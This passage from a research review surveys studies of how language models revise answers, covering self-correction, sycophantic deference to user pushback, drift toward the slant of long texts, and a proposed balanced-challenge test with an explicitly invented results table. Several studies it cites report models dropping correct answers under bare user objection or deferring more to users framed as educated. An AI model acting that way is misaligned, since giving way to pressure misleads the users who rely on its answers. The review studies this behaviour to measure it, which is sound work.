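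Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Qwen3-14B, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, recovered from 12% of the errors in its own replies with reasoning off. Adding "Wait" raised this to 87%, about the same as with reasoning on (84%). As in Filbry and colleagues' experiment, the answers improved with no change to the weights.

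The experiment probably overstates how much a model can gain in ordinary use. Tsui planted the errors, and when he collected real model mistakes and presented them in a user's message, models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right one.

Seeing an earlier answer can also make a model keep it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again after giving it advice, supposedly from another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid it. With the answer visible and no advice, it never changed. A model that has chosen under one frame may therefore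 keep its choice for a reason unrelated to the frame.

### Giving way to pushback

Models can also change an answer too easily. A user who writes "I don't think that's right" has given the model some evidence, since people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, but usually not much. For a question with two possible answers, suppose the model's confidence in its own answer is $p$ and the person who disagrees is right a share $s$ of the time. Bayes' rule gives its new confidence as

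$$p' = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)s}.$$

If a model is 95% confident in an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall only to 89%. Kumaran and colleagues compared models with this standard and found that the models gave too much weight to opposing advice.

The forum post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated* describes a test of Llama-2-13b-chat on 1,000 chats in which the model had solved a math problem correctly and the user insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason. Llama adopted the wrong answer 62% of the time. Altering the model's hidden states to make it treat the user as more educated raised the rate to 97%, and making it treat the user as less educated lowered the rate to 39%. An equally large change in a random direction had no effect.

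A reader objected that deferring to people who know more is sensible, so the writer tested the reverse case, in which the model was wrong and the user right. Llama accepted 86% of these corrections overall, with 99.5% accepted from an "educated" user and 64% from an "uneducated" one. It was only 24 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, and there was almost no difference for an "educated" user. Deference makes more sense when a claim is hard to check, but Llama could have redone the arithmetic. However, Llama is a very old model, and the writer tested only one kind of problem.

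In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) measured the effect of a user's objection separately from the effect of the answer the user suggests. Small open models almost never repaired an error when the user repeated the question or agreed with them. Telling them they were wrong without suggesting another answer made their answers less stable but seldom better. When the user suggested an answer, the models shifted toward it whether it was right or wrong. One test used 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B had already repeated once. Repeating the question up to the fifth turn fixed two, asking in a new chat fixed none, and stating the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

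Newer models differ widely in how often they adopt a user's answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave difficult multiple-choice questions to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and to two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Half were questions the model got right, paired with a user's claim for a wrong answer, and the rest were questions it got wrong, paired with a claim for the right one. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 78%.

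Much of the resistance to users that makes Opus 5 look far better than Sonnet 5 may be a general reluctance to change its answers. When the prompt described a source as reliable, such as a textbook or an expert, Opus 5 adopted the source's answer 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 98% of the time. Instructions not to defer to users also made the models less responsive to reliable sources.

Shapira and colleagues think models defer to a user's false claim mostly because they treat it as information and give it too much weight. In their experiment, the claim had about the same effect when the prompt said that only an independent grader would see the answer. This result counts against the usual explanation, which is that training on people's ratings teaches models to please them.

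Training against this behavior can have the same drawback. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four small models abandoned right answers after a user suggested a wrong one, and how often they corrected wrong answers after reading a relevant reference note. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned right answers 70.5% of the time and corrected wrong ones 60.7% of the time. On one set of questions, training it to resist pressure reduced unjustified changes by 33 points, but also reduced justified ones by 49 to 54 points. Training for both resistance to pressure and justified correction helped but did not reliably remove the conflict between them.

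### Drift over a long chat

An answer can also change when nobody has challenged it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to support or oppose statements on 51 political subjects, had them read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive writers, and asked again. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, and the other five models changed between 6.7% and 18.4%. The answers tended to shift toward the politics of the text.

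The same study had models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds, after which GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its positions. That figure is weaker evidence of drift, because GPT-5 may have changed some positions in response to good reasons from the other side. The political books also contain arguments, so the researchers tested whether these caused the changes by removing up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question. Grok 4's answers still changed about as often in most cases, which suggests that the general slant of the text mattered more than its arguments on the topic. But this test covered only ten topics, and the study's main figures also include any changes a model would have made if it had been asked the same question twice with nothing in between.

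Grok 4 only read the conservative texts, though *The malleable mind* (2026), an AIhub article about the study, uses the word "trained". Because the model's weights were fixed, the drift would not carry over to a new chat without the texts.

Even a short, neutral exchange can change how biased a model appears. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models, mostly from 2024, for nine biases, including framing. The models made each decision with no earlier messages, after a neutral user message, or after a message that showed one of the biases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the neutral message raised the average bias by 0.02 to 0.09 in seven models and lowered it by 0.10 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Biased messages mostly produced less bias than neutral ones, and a message that showed a particular bias did not bring out that bias any more than others did.

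These effects may not all come from the added message, because in the versions with a message, the model also read the scenario in two parts and replied in between. Weerasekara and colleagues also averaged the size of each shift regardless of direction, so a model whose answers became more erratic would look more biased too. Still, a test of revision should include chats with a neutral message, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of an extra turn for the effect of a challenge.

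### A balanced challenge

A model that changes its answer may be correcting it for a reason, giving way to pressure, or drifting, and these can look the same in a single chat. Researchers can tell them apart by challenging right and wrong answers equally often, with and without an argument, and comparing how often the model changes its answer in each case.

There is no sound argument against a right answer, so the matching condition has to use a flawed one of about the same length and confidence, such as a calculation with one false step. The challenge should not name an alternative answer, since Tran's models followed whatever answer they read. To measure drift, some chats should contain no challenge, only a neutral message or a long text that gives no reason to change the answer.

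Here are invented results for three models, with the share of answers that each changed:

| What comes before the second answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral message | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| A long text with no relevant argument | 4% | 6% | 25% |
| Right answer, challenge without an argument | 6% | 62% | 2% |
| Right answer, flawed argument | 12% | 70% | 3% |
| Wrong answer, challenge without an argument | 10% | 64% | 3% |
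| Wrong answer, valid argument | 78% | 80% | 8% |

Model A is the only one that responds mainly to good reasons. However, Model B would rank first in a test that only challenged wrong answers with valid arguments, and Model C would rank first if the test only measured whether models keep right answers under pressure.

We can measure this by taking the increase that a valid argument causes for wrong answers and subtracting the increase that a flawed one causes for right answers. The result is (78 − 10) − (12 − 6) = 62 points for Model A, (80 − 64) − (70 − 62) = 8 for Model B, and (8 − 3) − (3 − 2) = 4 for Model C. Model B changes its answer after almost any objection. Model C rarely does, but the long text changed a quarter of its answers, which a test with only challenges would have missed.

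With 100 answers in each condition, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so detecting smaller differences would require more data. Researchers should also record the new answer whenever a model changes one, because it can replace one wrong answer with another.

### Questions without a right answer

The disease problem has no right answer to restore, so only some of these findings apply to it, and the ones about checking apply best. Checking whether "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome is as easy as checking a solution to a logic puzzle, and a model that has both descriptions in its context should be able to do it reliably. If Tsui's blind spot matters here too, a model might notice a conflict between its two answers more readily when a user presents them as someone else's.

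When a model chooses the sure option under one description of a problem and the gamble under the other, neither choice is wrong on its own. The model therefore has no faulty step to locate and fix, unless its reasoning contains a false claim, such as that the gamble saves more people on average.

A model may also revise its answers for no reason. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to some words and away from others, and many clues are reasonable. When Stav and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reconsider its clues, it replaced about 99% of them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved. But a model that responded this way whenever it was asked to reconsider a framing problem would reverse consistent answers as readily as conflicting ones.

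A researcher can adapt the balanced challenge by replacing right and wrong answers with matching and conflicting ones. After a model answers both versions of the disease problem, the researcher either questions its answers without giving a reason or explains why the descriptions are equivalent. A model that responds to the reason should revise conflicting answers after the explanation and leave matching ones alone, as most of the Cornell students did with theirs. For the flawed argument, the researcher can falsely claim that "200 saved" and "300 die" out of 600 are equivalent. A model that chose differently in those two cases has no reason to revise its answers.

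The explanation should not recommend either program. If a user says to take the sure option and the model then takes it under both descriptions, its answers agree, but the user made the choice. Tran's results suggest that without a recommendation, small models at least might revise their answers much less often, since they seldom repaired an error unless the message contained the answer. Explaining that the two descriptions are equivalent would give them a relevant fact, but they would still have to work out how to use it.
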